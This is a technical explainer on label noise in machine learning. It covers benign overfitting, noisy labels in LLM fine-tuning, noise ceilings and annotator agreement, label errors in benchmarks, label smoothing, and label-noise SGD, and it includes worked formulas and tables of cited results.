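A model that has memorised its wrong labels can still be accurate on other inputs. Researchers call this benign overfitting, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats it as an unresolved puzzle about why deep learning generalises. Memorising does more harm when each wrong label affects predictions over a wider range of inputs.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, is an intermediate case. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, it will misclassify about 30% of clear-cut new inputs, however much training data it has. A model that fitted each wrong label only in a tiny region around that example, and followed the general pattern everywhere else, would lose almost no accuracy on new inputs.

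In linear regression, noisy targets can do little harm or a great deal, depending on the number of inputs. Suppose there are 100 training examples with random noise of variance *σ*² in the targets, and *d* independent, normally distributed inputs of equal variance. If more than one model fits the data perfectly, gradient descent starting from zero converges to the one with the smallest coefficients. In the resulting model, the noise adds an expected squared error on new inputs of *dσ*²/(99 − *d*) if *d* is below 99, and 100*σ*²/(*d* − 101) if *d* is above 101.

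| Coefficients, *d* | Fits every noisy target? | Error due to noise, in units of *σ*² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 0.11 |
| 50 | No | 1.0 |
| 90 | No | 10 |
| 110 | Yes | 11 |
| 200 | Yes | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | Yes | 0.11 |

This rise and fall is the core of double descent, in which test error rises as a model grows, peaks when the model is just large enough to fit every target, and then falls again. At the peak, the model has barely enough coefficients to fit the noise, so they have to be huge. A model with 1,000 coefficients can spread the noise over many directions, so the noise has little effect on its predictions for new inputs.

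The last row is only a partial success. Because all inputs are equally strong, the model spreads the real signal as thinly as the noise and captures only about a tenth of the signal. Overfitting is benign when the signal lies in a few strong directions and many weak ones absorb the noise.

Real networks don't reliably meet that condition. Arpit and colleagues found that MNIST models needed more capacity to reach their best performance when some of the training inputs were noise, and they suggest that the extra capacity lets a network fit noise without disturbing the real pattern. They saw no such relationship with random labels on CIFAR-10. The steady rise in test error that Zhang and colleagues observed also shows that memorising label noise usually makes a network less accurate on test data.

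### What noisy labels do to a language model in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has useful internal features, so it has less to learn from the labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tests how well this protects against label noise, using three models that are small or old by current standards. For sentiment classification, the labels were flipped at random.

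| Model | Clean labels | *e* = 0.2 | *e* = 0.3 | *e* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

With enough data and no memorising, all of these figures should stay close to the clean one, since *e* is always below one half. The models' scores mostly fell only a little at 20% noise but fell a lot at 40%. The results were also erratic. Llama-2 did better at 30% noise than with clean labels, and on question answering it scored 52 at 30% noise but 74 at 40%. Spelling and grammar mistakes in the inputs usually made little difference.

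The same experiments made a layer-by-layer comparison of models trained on clean labels and models trained on noisy ones. The early layers remained very similar. The differences were generally largest in the later layers, where the information needed for the task is concentrated. The ranking of the words each layer attends to changed only slightly. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) similarly reports that deep networks in general store memorised labels in the last few layers.

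If noisy labels do most of their damage near the network's output, a small clean set may be enough to repair it. *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested this by using a few clean labels to fit a simple linear model to the internal features of a network trained on noisy ones. In one task, every target included random noise averaging +10, so the network's predictions were badly off, but its internal features still varied almost linearly with the true answers. The method worked best for networks whose design suited the task.

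### Why errors that propagate do more harm

When the target is a worked solution, each step is a smaller target, and a mistake can affect just that step or every later step too. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each with a 10% chance of introducing a mistake. If mistakes stay local, 90% of steps are right on average. If they carry forward, 59% of steps are right on average, and 35% of solutions end correctly.

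Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, compared the two kinds of error on arithmetic, using a 410-million-parameter model. For local errors, they computed a correct solution and then changed digits at random. The model learned addition perfectly even with 70% of the digits changed in every training solution, and failed only at about 90%. For propagating errors, they changed numbers during the computation, so later steps used the wrong values. Performance collapsed on every task once the rate passed 50%, and lower rates also hurt it.

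A proposed explanation is that a model predicts each step from several earlier ones. If an error is confined to one step, the remaining steps still follow from the true values and outweigh it. If the error carries forward, the later steps are consistent with it, and the model has few correct steps left to learn from.

Experiments on larger models fit this account. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,618 long solutions and averaged its scores on four mathematics tests.

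| Training solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| All digits randomised | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps replaced by inserted ones | 44.5% |

Solutions with wrong final answers were nearly as useful for training as correct ones. Similarly, *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 30.7% to 43.8% after training only on solutions with wrong answers. Solutions with wrong answers are often mostly right. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) read ten from one model and found that six had only minor problems, while four of ten solutions with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. The share of wrong final answers is therefore a poor measure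 of the noise in worked solutions.

Chandra and colleagues then mixed in solutions that were flawed throughout. A 2-billion-parameter model scored 12% on a mathematics test before any fine-tuning. It scored 23% after training on solutions with correct answers, 18% when a quarter of the solutions were flawed throughout, and 8% when all of them were.

The position of an error matters as well. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 360 corrupted versions of a set of school mathematics problems. As the corrupted share rose to 100%, the average score fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. Errors in the first equation lowered scores more than errors in the last, as the propagation account predicts. But the most harmful combination was correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer, where no error propagates. A likely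 reason is that these examples teach the model to ignore its own reasoning when it gives the final answer, the only part that was scored.

Reinforcement learning then brought the models back to about 60%, almost the same as after clean fine-tuning. It rewarded correct answers, so the recovery depended on clean supervision at this later stage.

### Do special methods still beat plain training?

Researchers have developed many methods for noisy labels, including corrected losses, losses that limit the influence of any one example, and procedures that discard suspicious examples. There is less reason to use them when the model starts with good features. In the previous section, a plain linear classifier on pretrained features reached 95.7% with 40% of its training labels wrong, which leaves little room for improvement.

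Li, Zhang and colleagues found that DivideMix, a leading method, helped greatly when the network's design suited the task, but otherwise barely helped and sometimes reduced accuracy. They also note that such methods do less well on realistic noise than on randomly flipped labels.

For language models, one promising approach is to change the loss. The usual loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the target. Each training step raises the target's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, so the targets with the lowest probability have the most influence. Using −*p* as the loss multiplies this factor by *p*. At *p* = 0.01, it falls from 0.99 to about 0.01, and the label has almost no effect. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) reports that training with −*p* remained robust on a question-answering task with a small amount of label noise, while training with the usual loss collapsed.

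This loss relies on the model's existing predictions over the labels, which is sensible only if those predictions are good. On an unfamiliar task, the model can give a correct label as low a probability as a wrong one, and training then ignores both. Another option is to restrict how much of the model can change, but the evidence is mixed. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites earlier work in which training only a small set of added parameters was more robust than full fine-tuning, but in its own test with GPT-2 at 40% noise, the first method scored 73.9% and full fine-tuning scored 75.5%.

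These results don't show a general advantage for special methods on good pretrained models. Plain training with early stopping is a reasonable default when errors are random and the correct label is clearly more common than any single wrong label. A robust loss is easy enough to try as well, and a modest test set with clean labels will show whether it helps.

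## What is a noise ceiling, and can a model beat its labels?

The noise ceiling of a test is the score a perfect model would get on it, given that some of the test's targets are wrong. The ceiling limits only the measured score. Random errors average out in training, so a model can become much more accurate than the people who labeled its data. If the same people also label the test set, the score will understate how good the model is.

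### Scoring a model against wrong labels

Suppose each question has two possible answers, a model is right with probability *a*, and the test labels have flip rate *e*. The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If its mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's, this happens with probability

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*).

For a perfect model this equals 1 − *e*, the noise ceiling.

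If annotators are right 75% of the time, two of them agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of questions. A perfect model scores 75% against one annotator's labels, and a model that is right 95% of the time scores 72.5%. The second model makes a fifth as many mistakes as an annotator, but someone who saw only its 72.5% score might think it slightly worse than the annotators.

| True accuracy | Score at *e* = 0.1 | Score at *e* = 0.25 | Score at *e* = 0.4 |
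|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 70% | 62.5% | 55% |
| 95% | 86% | 72.5% | 59% |
| 100% | 90% | 75% | 60% |

As in training, the noise shrinks every gap between models to 1 − 2*e* of its true size. Anyone who knows the flip rate *e* can recover the true accuracy with *a* = (score − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*), but this magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 test questions, a score of 72.5% has a margin of error of about 2.8 points. At *e* = 0.25, that score corresponds to a true accuracy of 95% with a margin of about 5.5 points, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 90% to 100%.

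Collecting several labels per question raises the ceiling. The majority vote of five such annotators is right 89.6% of the time, and the 95%-accurate model scores 85.7% against it. If questions have many possible answers, a wrong answer from the model rarely matches a wrong label, so the score is close to *a*(1 − *e*).

### Why annotator agreement is not an upper limit

In this example the annotators agree with each other 62.5% of the time. Both models score well above that because an accurate model adds very few mistakes to the comparison, far fewer than a second annotator would.

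A model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other, although many researchers treat agreement between annotators as the limit on a model's performance. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated two annotators who label the same inputs with the same amount of random inconsistency. They trained a simple model on 1,000 examples, each labeled by only one of the two. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the annotators agreed with each other at 0.16 and the model agreed with them at about 0.35. The model's agreement was usually still higher when the annotators applied different thresholds, but it was lower when they relied heavily on information that the model didn't have.

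The belief can lead researchers to replace datasets that might still be useful. Richie and colleagues describe one group that collected a new word-similarity dataset because models had reached the level of annotator agreement on the older ones.

A recent example comes from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), in which three experts compared each pair of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and the paper calls this a "practical upper bound" for models trained on the labels. If each pair has a right answer and experts make mistakes independently at the same rate, an agreement rate of *A* implies a ceiling of

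(1 + √(2*A* − 1))/2

against one expert's labels. That is about 83% here, and about 92% against the majority of three. The paper's model scored 65.7%, so it may have much more room to improve than the comparison with 71.4% suggests.

It is sometimes possible to show that a model beats its labellers without knowing any of the right answers. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, combine two bounds:

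- Two annotators agree at least as often as they are both right. If one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, and they are equally accurate, their accuracy is at most the square root of their agreement rate. In the example, this is √0.625, or 79%.
- A model's score is at most its true accuracy, provided that on mislabeled questions it gives the right answer at least as often as it repeats the wrong label.

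The 95% model scores 85.7% against the majority of five annotators. This is above 79%, so the model must be more accurate than a typical annotator. Its score of 72.5% against a single annotator would not have shown this. Under these assumptions, Xu and colleagues found that by 2021 some models were very probably better than the average annotator at judging sentiment or deciding whether one sentence implies another. The second assumption fails for a model that has learned its labellers' systematic mistakes.

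### The ceiling on a correlation

For numeric targets, researchers often score a model by the correlation between its predictions and the measurements. Write each measurement as *Y* = *s* + noise, where *s* is the average measurement for that input. The noise is unrelated to the input, so a model's predictions *f* can only covary with *s*. A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so

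corr(*f*, *Y*) = cov(*f*, *s*) / (sd(*f*) sd(*Y*)) ≤ sd(*s*)/sd(*Y*).

A model reaches this limit if its predictions equal *s*, up to a change of scale and offset. The square of the limit, var(*s*)/var(*Y*), is called the target's reliability, *ρ*. It is the share of the target's variance that repeats when someone measures the same input again. The noise ceiling is therefore √*ρ*, as *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) shows. If signal and noise have equal variance, *ρ* = 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.71.

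Estimating *ρ* requires repeated measurements. Two measurements of the same inputs share *s* but not their noise, so their covariance is var(*s*) and their correlation is *ρ*. If they correlate at 0.25, a perfect model would correlate with either of them at 0.5, so the ceiling is higher than the agreement between measurements, as it is with accuracy.

Averaging *k* measurements divides the noise variance by *k*, which raises the reliability to

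*ρ*ₖ = *kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published separately in 1910 for tests of mental ability.

| Measurements averaged, *k* | Ceiling if *ρ* = 0.25 | Ceiling if *ρ* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

Researchers who have many repeats usually split them at random into two halves, correlate the averages of the halves, and apply the formula with *k* = 2 to get the reliability of the full set. They then take the square root and average the result over many such splits.

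If both sides of a comparison are noisy, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by √(*ρ*₁*ρ*₂), where *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ are the reliabilities of the two sides. A model that always makes the same prediction for the same input has a reliability of 1, so the multiplier is √*ρ*, where *ρ* is the reliability of the target. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applied the full formula to language models. It measured how much irrelevant text changed a model's accuracy on each question, and found almost no correlation between models. Noise would have reduced a true correlation of 0.30 only to about 0.22, so it couldn't explain why the observed correlation was near zero.

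A model can therefore predict one sample of people's responses better than a second sample does. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) ranked survey questions by how much answers differed with ideology. The rankings from two random halves of the respondents correlated at 0.35, while a fine-tuned model's predictions correlated at 0.47 with the ranking from a single half. That is still below the ceiling of √0.35 ≈ 0.59.

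*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.371 for one person's rating of a language learner's speech. One rater correlates with the consensus at 0.62. This "single-human ceiling" is a human baseline, which a model can exceed. The consensus has a reliability of 0.979, which by the Spearman–Brown formula corresponds to about 80 ratings, so a perfect model could correlate with it at 0.99.

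### A limit on the score or a limit on learning

The noise ceiling depends only on the test labels. Better training data won't raise it, and clean test labels remove it even if the training labels stay noisy. The linear classifier that reached 95.7% after training on 40% wrong labels would have scored about 58% if 40% of the test labels had also been wrong, in ways unrelated to the classifier's own errors.

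The ceiling matters most when comparing good models. At *e* = 0.25, improving true accuracy from 95% to 99% raises the score by only two points, which random variation can easily hide on a small test. The ceiling is rarely the main problem for a model that is barely better than guessing.

Three separate things can limit what the model learns. Random label errors reduce the effective sample size, the inputs may lack information that the labellers used, and the labellers may share mistakes.

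If the labellers share mistakes, a model's score can exceed the ceiling calculated for random errors. A model that copies labeller B, who takes every sarcastic review literally, scores 100% against B's labels but is right 70% of the time. A score clearly above a well-estimated ceiling is therefore a reason to look for shared mistakes or leaked test labels.

### How often are test labels wrong?

Even tests written by experts can contain many errors. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. If all of those errors had made the answer key wrong, a perfect model would have scored only about 58% on the old version.

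Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check them with help from models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. "Revised" covers ambiguous wording as well as wrong answers, so these counts don't give a rate of wrong labels. After the revision, eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong.

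Checking every question takes a lot of work, so researchers look for suspicious ones first. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) did this using the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Stronger models are normally more likely than weaker ones to match the answer key, so if they are less likely to match it on some question, the key is probably wrong.

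Of the 874 flagged questions, 81% had a wrong answer key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. These rates imply that roughly 6–7% of all the questions had a bad or debatable key. A language model made these assessments using several strong models' judgments, so a mistake common to strong models could be counted as an error in the key.

Many of the errors came from automatic labelling rules or from older datasets whose labels nobody had rechecked. Land and Bikel also point out that near-tied pairs may be usable for training, where noise averages out over many examples, but make poor test questions.

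One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar models. The wrong labels therefore raised its score. Its developers may have trained it on data that overlapped with the tests, or tuned it too closely to them.

The error rate among flagged questions is a poor guide to the error rate of a whole test. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, a verifier found that 23.8% of the flagged questions it checked had wrong labels and 65.4% had correct ones. The number of confirmed errors also depends on the judge. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 of the 8,552 test pairs in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences. One AI judge confirmed 191 errors, but at least two of three judges agreed on only 118, and all three agreed on 38.

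### How much do people agree about model outputs?

How often graders agree depends largely on whether they have something definite to check. *MKA* (2026) had experts mark professional work against factual criteria, such as whether a computed value was correct, and they almost always agreed. Two graders in *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) judged answers against a reference answer and agreed somewhat less. Experts in *GDPval* (2025) chose the better of two pieces of professional work and agreed much less, even though they spent over an hour on each comparison on average.

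| What people judged | People agree | Ceiling against one person | Automated grader agrees with people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual criteria | 99.8% | 99.9% | 96.2% | *MKA* |
| Correctness, given a reference answer | 92.7% | 96% | 91–93% | *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* |
| Better of two pieces of work | 71% | 82% | 66% | *GDPval* |

The ceilings assume that mistakes are independent and that every question has a right answer, which is most doubtful in the last row. Under those assumptions, GDPval's automated grader is right about 75% of the time and an expert about 82%, so the gap in accuracy is about seven points, compared with five points in agreement.

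An AI judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other has matched a typical person, but higher agreement is still possible. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), chance-corrected agreement between people was 0.801, and the AI judges that qualified as human-like scored between 0.781 and 0.816.

### How estimates of the ceiling go wrong

According to *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*, the most common mistake with correlations is to use the reliability as the ceiling instead of its square root. If the reliability is 0.67, the ceiling is √0.67, or about 0.82. A model whose correlation with the target is 0.6 has therefore reached 73% of the ceiling, but dividing by 0.67 would give 90%.

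Small samples give very uncertain ceilings. If two annotators who are each right 75% of the time both label 50 questions, their observed agreement will typically be between 49% and 76%. The formula then gives a ceiling of up to 86%, or no ceiling if agreement is below 50%. With 1,000 questions, the estimated ceiling typically falls between about 72% and 78%.

Weak signals can also bias the ceiling upward. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, show that replacing negative reliability estimates with zero raises the average, because it removes estimates that are too low by chance and keeps those that are too high. In contrast, if a model can adapt to each person who supplies the repeats, it can predict some of the differences between them, so a ceiling that treats those differences as noise is too low. When only such a lower bound is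 available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the score divided by that bound, capped at 1.

Another mistake is to compare a person with a majority that includes that person's own vote. *TASTE* (2026) reports that a single designer matches a five-person panel 74.1% of the time, and uses this as a ceiling for models. It calculates this figure as the share of the five votes that went to the winner. Five people tossing coins would score 68.75%, so most of the 74.1% could arise without any shared taste.

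Mistakes that annotators share are harder to detect, because reliability measures whether labelling again would give the same target, not whether the target is correct. A panel of people like labeller B would agree perfectly, which implies a ceiling of 100%, even though their labels would be wrong on 30% of reviews.

AI judges can have the same problem. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 AI judges with human raters in eight languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58–66% of the level between people. Most of that gap closed on the one criterion with a checkable answer.

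## When does noise in the targets help training?

Noise in the targets can help when it acts as a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Researchers therefore sometimes add noise to correct labels. The gains are usually small, and random noise is easy to generate, so noisy targets are worth collecting only if they help more than random noise alone would.

### Label smoothing

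Label smoothing replaces each label with a mixture of that label and a uniform guess. With *K* classes and a smoothing rate *r*, the labeled class gets a target probability of 1 − *r* + *r*/*K*, and every other class gets *r*/*K*. With ten classes and *r* = 0.1, these are 0.91 and 0.01. The loss becomes

−(1 − *r*) log *p*(label) − (*r*/*K*) Σ log *p*ₖ.

The loss under label smoothing at rate *r* equals the average loss if each label had a probability *r* of being replaced by a class drawn at random. With two classes, half of those draws would pick the original label, so smoothing at rate *r* corresponds to a flip rate *e* = *r*/2. Rolnick and colleagues used the same loss, up to a constant factor, with *r* = α/(1 + α) to simulate an infinitely large batch.

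Without smoothing, a model can always lower its loss on a correctly labeled example by becoming more confident. With smoothing, the loss in the example above is lowest when the model gives the labeled class a probability of 0.91, and it rises if the model becomes more confident than that.

Fine-tuning tends to make language models overconfident, and smoothing reduces this. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on two datasets, with and without smoothing at *r* = 0.1. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, on two multilingual tests. Smoothing lowered the error in all 12 comparisons, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points. In the most extreme case, the error of a 2-billion-parameter model fell from 0.317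 to 0.044.

The benefit of label smoothing can depend on model size. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025), it was clear for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but much smaller for the 3-billion and 1-billion versions. The proposed reason is that a small model with a large vocabulary is less able to become overconfident.

### Noisy labels are already smoothed

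If smoothing imitates label noise, a dataset with random errors has already had some smoothing. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, worked out how much more to add. Suppose the best smoothing rate on clean two-way labels would be *r*\*. Random flips multiply the label's margin by 1 − 2*e*, and smoothing multiplies it by 1 − *r*. Setting the product equal to 1 − *r*\* gives

*r* = (*r*\* − 2*e*)/(1 − 2*e*).

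If *r*\* = 0.2, the best rate is zero at *e* = 0.1 and −1 at *e* = 0.3. A negative rate makes the targets more extreme than the labels. With *r*\* = 0 and *e* = 0.3, the formula gives *r* = −1.5, which puts a weight of 1.75 on the observed label and −0.75 on the other. These are the same weights as in the corrected loss from the section on how much one label teaches, because negative smoothing and loss correction are the same method when the flip rates are equal.

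The table shows part of their results on a small dataset of DNA sequences, with clean test labels.

| Smoothing rate *r* | Clean labels | *e* = 0.2 | *e* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 98.0% | 91.9% | 76.0% |
| 0 | 97.6% | 92.6% | 80.6% |
| −1 | 95.6% | 93.2% | 81.9% |
| −8 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 84.5% |

The formula correctly predicts that the best smoothing rate moves from positive to negative as the noise rises, but it doesn't give the right values. Even with *r*\* = 0, the predicted rate is −0.67 at *e* = 0.2 and −4 at *e* = 0.4, but −8 did at least as well as either. On larger image datasets, training with negative smoothing sometimes got stuck in poor solutions, and a period of ordinary training beforehand helped.

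A flexible model with unlimited data wouldn't need the correction to rank the classes correctly. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) suggests that correction may help in practice because data are limited. But limited data can also favour ordinary smoothing. If an input appears only once and its label is wrong, correction makes the model more confident in that label, whereas smoothing makes it less confident. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) recommends smoothing as the safer choice for such rare inputs.

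### Fresh flips at every step

Flipping labels at random during training has the same average effect as smoothing them, but it also adds fluctuations, which matter most after the model has fitted its data.

With a squared loss, each example's gradient is proportional to the difference between the model's output and the target. Once the model fits every target exactly, these differences are all zero and training stops, even if the solution is poor. Adding fresh noise to the targets keeps the differences away from zero, so the parameters keep moving. Wrong labels that stay the same throughout training don't have this effect, because a large enough network can fit them too.

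A model with two parameters shows where the movement leads. Let its output be *ab*, and let the only training target be 1. Any pair with *ab* = 1 fits perfectly, including *a* = 2 and *b* = ½. If *g* is the output minus the current target and *η* is the step size, one step of gradient descent changes *a* to *a* − *ηgb* and *b* to *b* − *ηga*. Squaring and subtracting gives

new (*a*² − *b*²) = (1 − *η*²*g*²) × old (*a*² − *b*²).

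Without noise, *g* = 0 and the imbalance does not change. With fresh noise, the imbalance shrinks until *a* and *b* are both close to 1. At *η* = 0.1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, it halves about every 250 steps. The curvature of the loss at a solution, which measures how quickly the loss rises when the parameters move, is *a*² + *b*². This curvature falls from 4.25 to 2, the lowest value of any perfect fit, so the noise moves the model to the flattest solution. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) analyses a two-factor model of this kind and finds that the rate of this drift is proportional to the squared step size times the noise variance for small steps, and somewhat faster than that for larger ones.

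Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, proved a version of this for general models. Training with fresh noise of variance *σ*² approaches a solution that balances

training loss + (*ησ*²/*B*) × *R*,

where *B* is the batch size and *R* penalises curvature. For small steps, *R* is a quarter of the total curvature over all directions. Larger steps, smaller batches and noisier targets therefore all strengthen the regularisation.

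They then tested whether the noise could improve two image classifiers that fitted every CIFAR-10 training label but scored only 76% and 48% on test images. Ordinary training would have left these networks as they were. With 20% of labels flipped afresh at each step, the first network matched the accuracy of ordinary training from a random start, and the second fell short of it by at most one percentage point.

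In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did find an improvement of about 1.5 percentage points over a normal run on CIFAR-10, at flip rates between 5% and 20%. Their runs left out momentum and weight decay, which are standard in training and also affect regularisation, so the gain might be smaller in a typical set-up. In their theory, the noise first shrinks the large weights in the first layer, much as it shrinks the larger factor in the example above. The weights then line up with the true pattern.

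Flat solutions are useful partly because they are often simple. In *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023), fresh label noise led to a simpler solution with much lower test loss when recovering a matrix from limited data. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) similarly found that injected noise leads to solutions with fewer non-zero coefficients. It also notes that too much noise slows training or prevents it from converging, and in its experiment it used noise only for the first 1,000 steps.

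### When the inputs are mostly noise

Fresh label flips can also stop a model from memorising irrelevant details of its inputs. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* analyses a simple case in which each input has two parts. One part contains a fixed pattern whose sign gives the correct label, and the other contains random numbers unrelated to the label. The signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the pattern relative to the typical size of the random part, and it counts as low below roughly 1/√*n* for *n* training examples.

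When each training example combines a pattern with a random part, a two-layer network can fit the data by learning the pattern or by memorising the random parts. Memorising is faster when the pattern is weak relative to the random part. Standard gradient descent then provably drives the training loss towards zero, but the network still misclassifies at least 24% of new examples. Flipping a small, freshly chosen share of the labels at each step keeps the training loss well above zero, but makes the test error very small when the inputs have many dimensions.

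The flips help because every example contains the pattern, while each random part belongs to only one example. At any step, a few flipped labels barely change the total push towards the pattern, but they reverse the push on the random parts of the flipped examples. The reversal is stronger if the network is already confident about those examples. Memorisation therefore levels off while the network keeps learning the pattern. The flip rate has to be high enough for this to happen reliably, but low enough that the noise doesn't outweigh the true labels.

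A simulation with 200 training examples, 2,000 dimensions and a label flip rate of 0.1 matched the theory's predictions. The training loss hovered around 0.5 while test accuracy steadily improved. A more realistic experiment used an image classifier trained on part of CIFAR-10, with increasing amounts of noise added to the fine detail of the images. Label flips always helped, and their advantage grew as the signal weakened.

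This result is about noisy inputs with correct labels, and the proof covers only one kind of small network. A developer who has clean labels can add the flips and remove them, so the result doesn't imply that a buyer should prefer noisy labels.

### Slight noise in pre-training

Noise can also affect a model's features in ways that show up only when someone reuses them for another task. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, pre-trained image models with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% noise. They added the noise by randomly changing labels for models that learned from class labels, and by swapping captions between photographs for models that learned to match the two.

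They then froze each model and trained a linear classifier on its features. For 14 familiar tasks, the training and test images came from the same source. For the unfamiliar tasks, the test images were of a different kind, such as sketches instead of photographs. *Impact of Noisy Supervision in Foundation Model Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to a second architecture and other ways of adapting the models. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with pre-training on the original data.

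| Model and pre-training targets | Familiar, 5% noise | Unfamiliar, 5% noise | Familiar, 30% noise | Unfamiliar, 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, class labels | +0.59 | −0.41 | −2.11 | −2.12 |
| ResNet-50, captions | +0.84 | −0.87 | −1.51 | −3.82 |
| ViT-B, class labels | +0.72 | −1.85 | −2.66 | −5.63 |
| ViT-B, captions | +0.27 | −1.83 | −1.92 | −6.02 |

A little noise helped slightly on familiar data and hurt on unfamiliar data in all four cases. Fine-tuning the whole model instead of only a linear classifier reduced the gains from 5% noise to between 0.03 and 0.43 points. On object detection, the gain was about 0.1 points.

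Chen and colleagues explain both effects by how the features vary across images. Noise spreads this variation over more directions, which gives a linear classifier more directions to use. It also weakens the strongest direction, whose strength they associate with better transfer to new kinds of data. The evidence for this explanation is mostly correlational, but they also tested a remedy based on it, passing the frozen features through a small extra network with penalties that spread out the features while preserving the strongest direction. With this remedy, the model pre-trained on clean data did best on the familiar tasks, so the benefit on those tasks did not require noisy pre-training.

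### Adding a noisy target as a second objective

A noisy signal doesn't have to replace the main target. A developer can keep the clean labels and add the noisy signal as an auxiliary objective, usually with a separate output layer on top of shared features. The combined loss is

*L* = *L*(main) + *β* *L*(auxiliary),

where *β* is the weight of the second objective. Suppose the auxiliary target is *s* + *u*, where *s* depends on the input and *u* is random noise with mean zero and variance *σ*². If *f* is the auxiliary output and the auxiliary loss is half the squared error, the gradient for one example is

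∇*L* = ∇*L*(main) + *β*(*f* − *s*)∇*f* − *βu*∇*f*.

The last term has mean zero, but it adds *β*²*σ*²‖∇*f*‖² to the variance of the gradient. Averaging over a batch of *B* examples divides this added variance by *B*.

If the auxiliary target is pure noise, *s* is the same constant for every input, and the middle term only pulls the auxiliary output towards that constant. In label smoothing, the constant is a uniform guess and the pull acts on the main prediction, which reduces its confidence. A separate output layer can produce the constant without using the shared features, and as its weights on those features shrink, it influences them less. A pure-noise target then does little except make training less steady, unless the network starts to memorise the noise.

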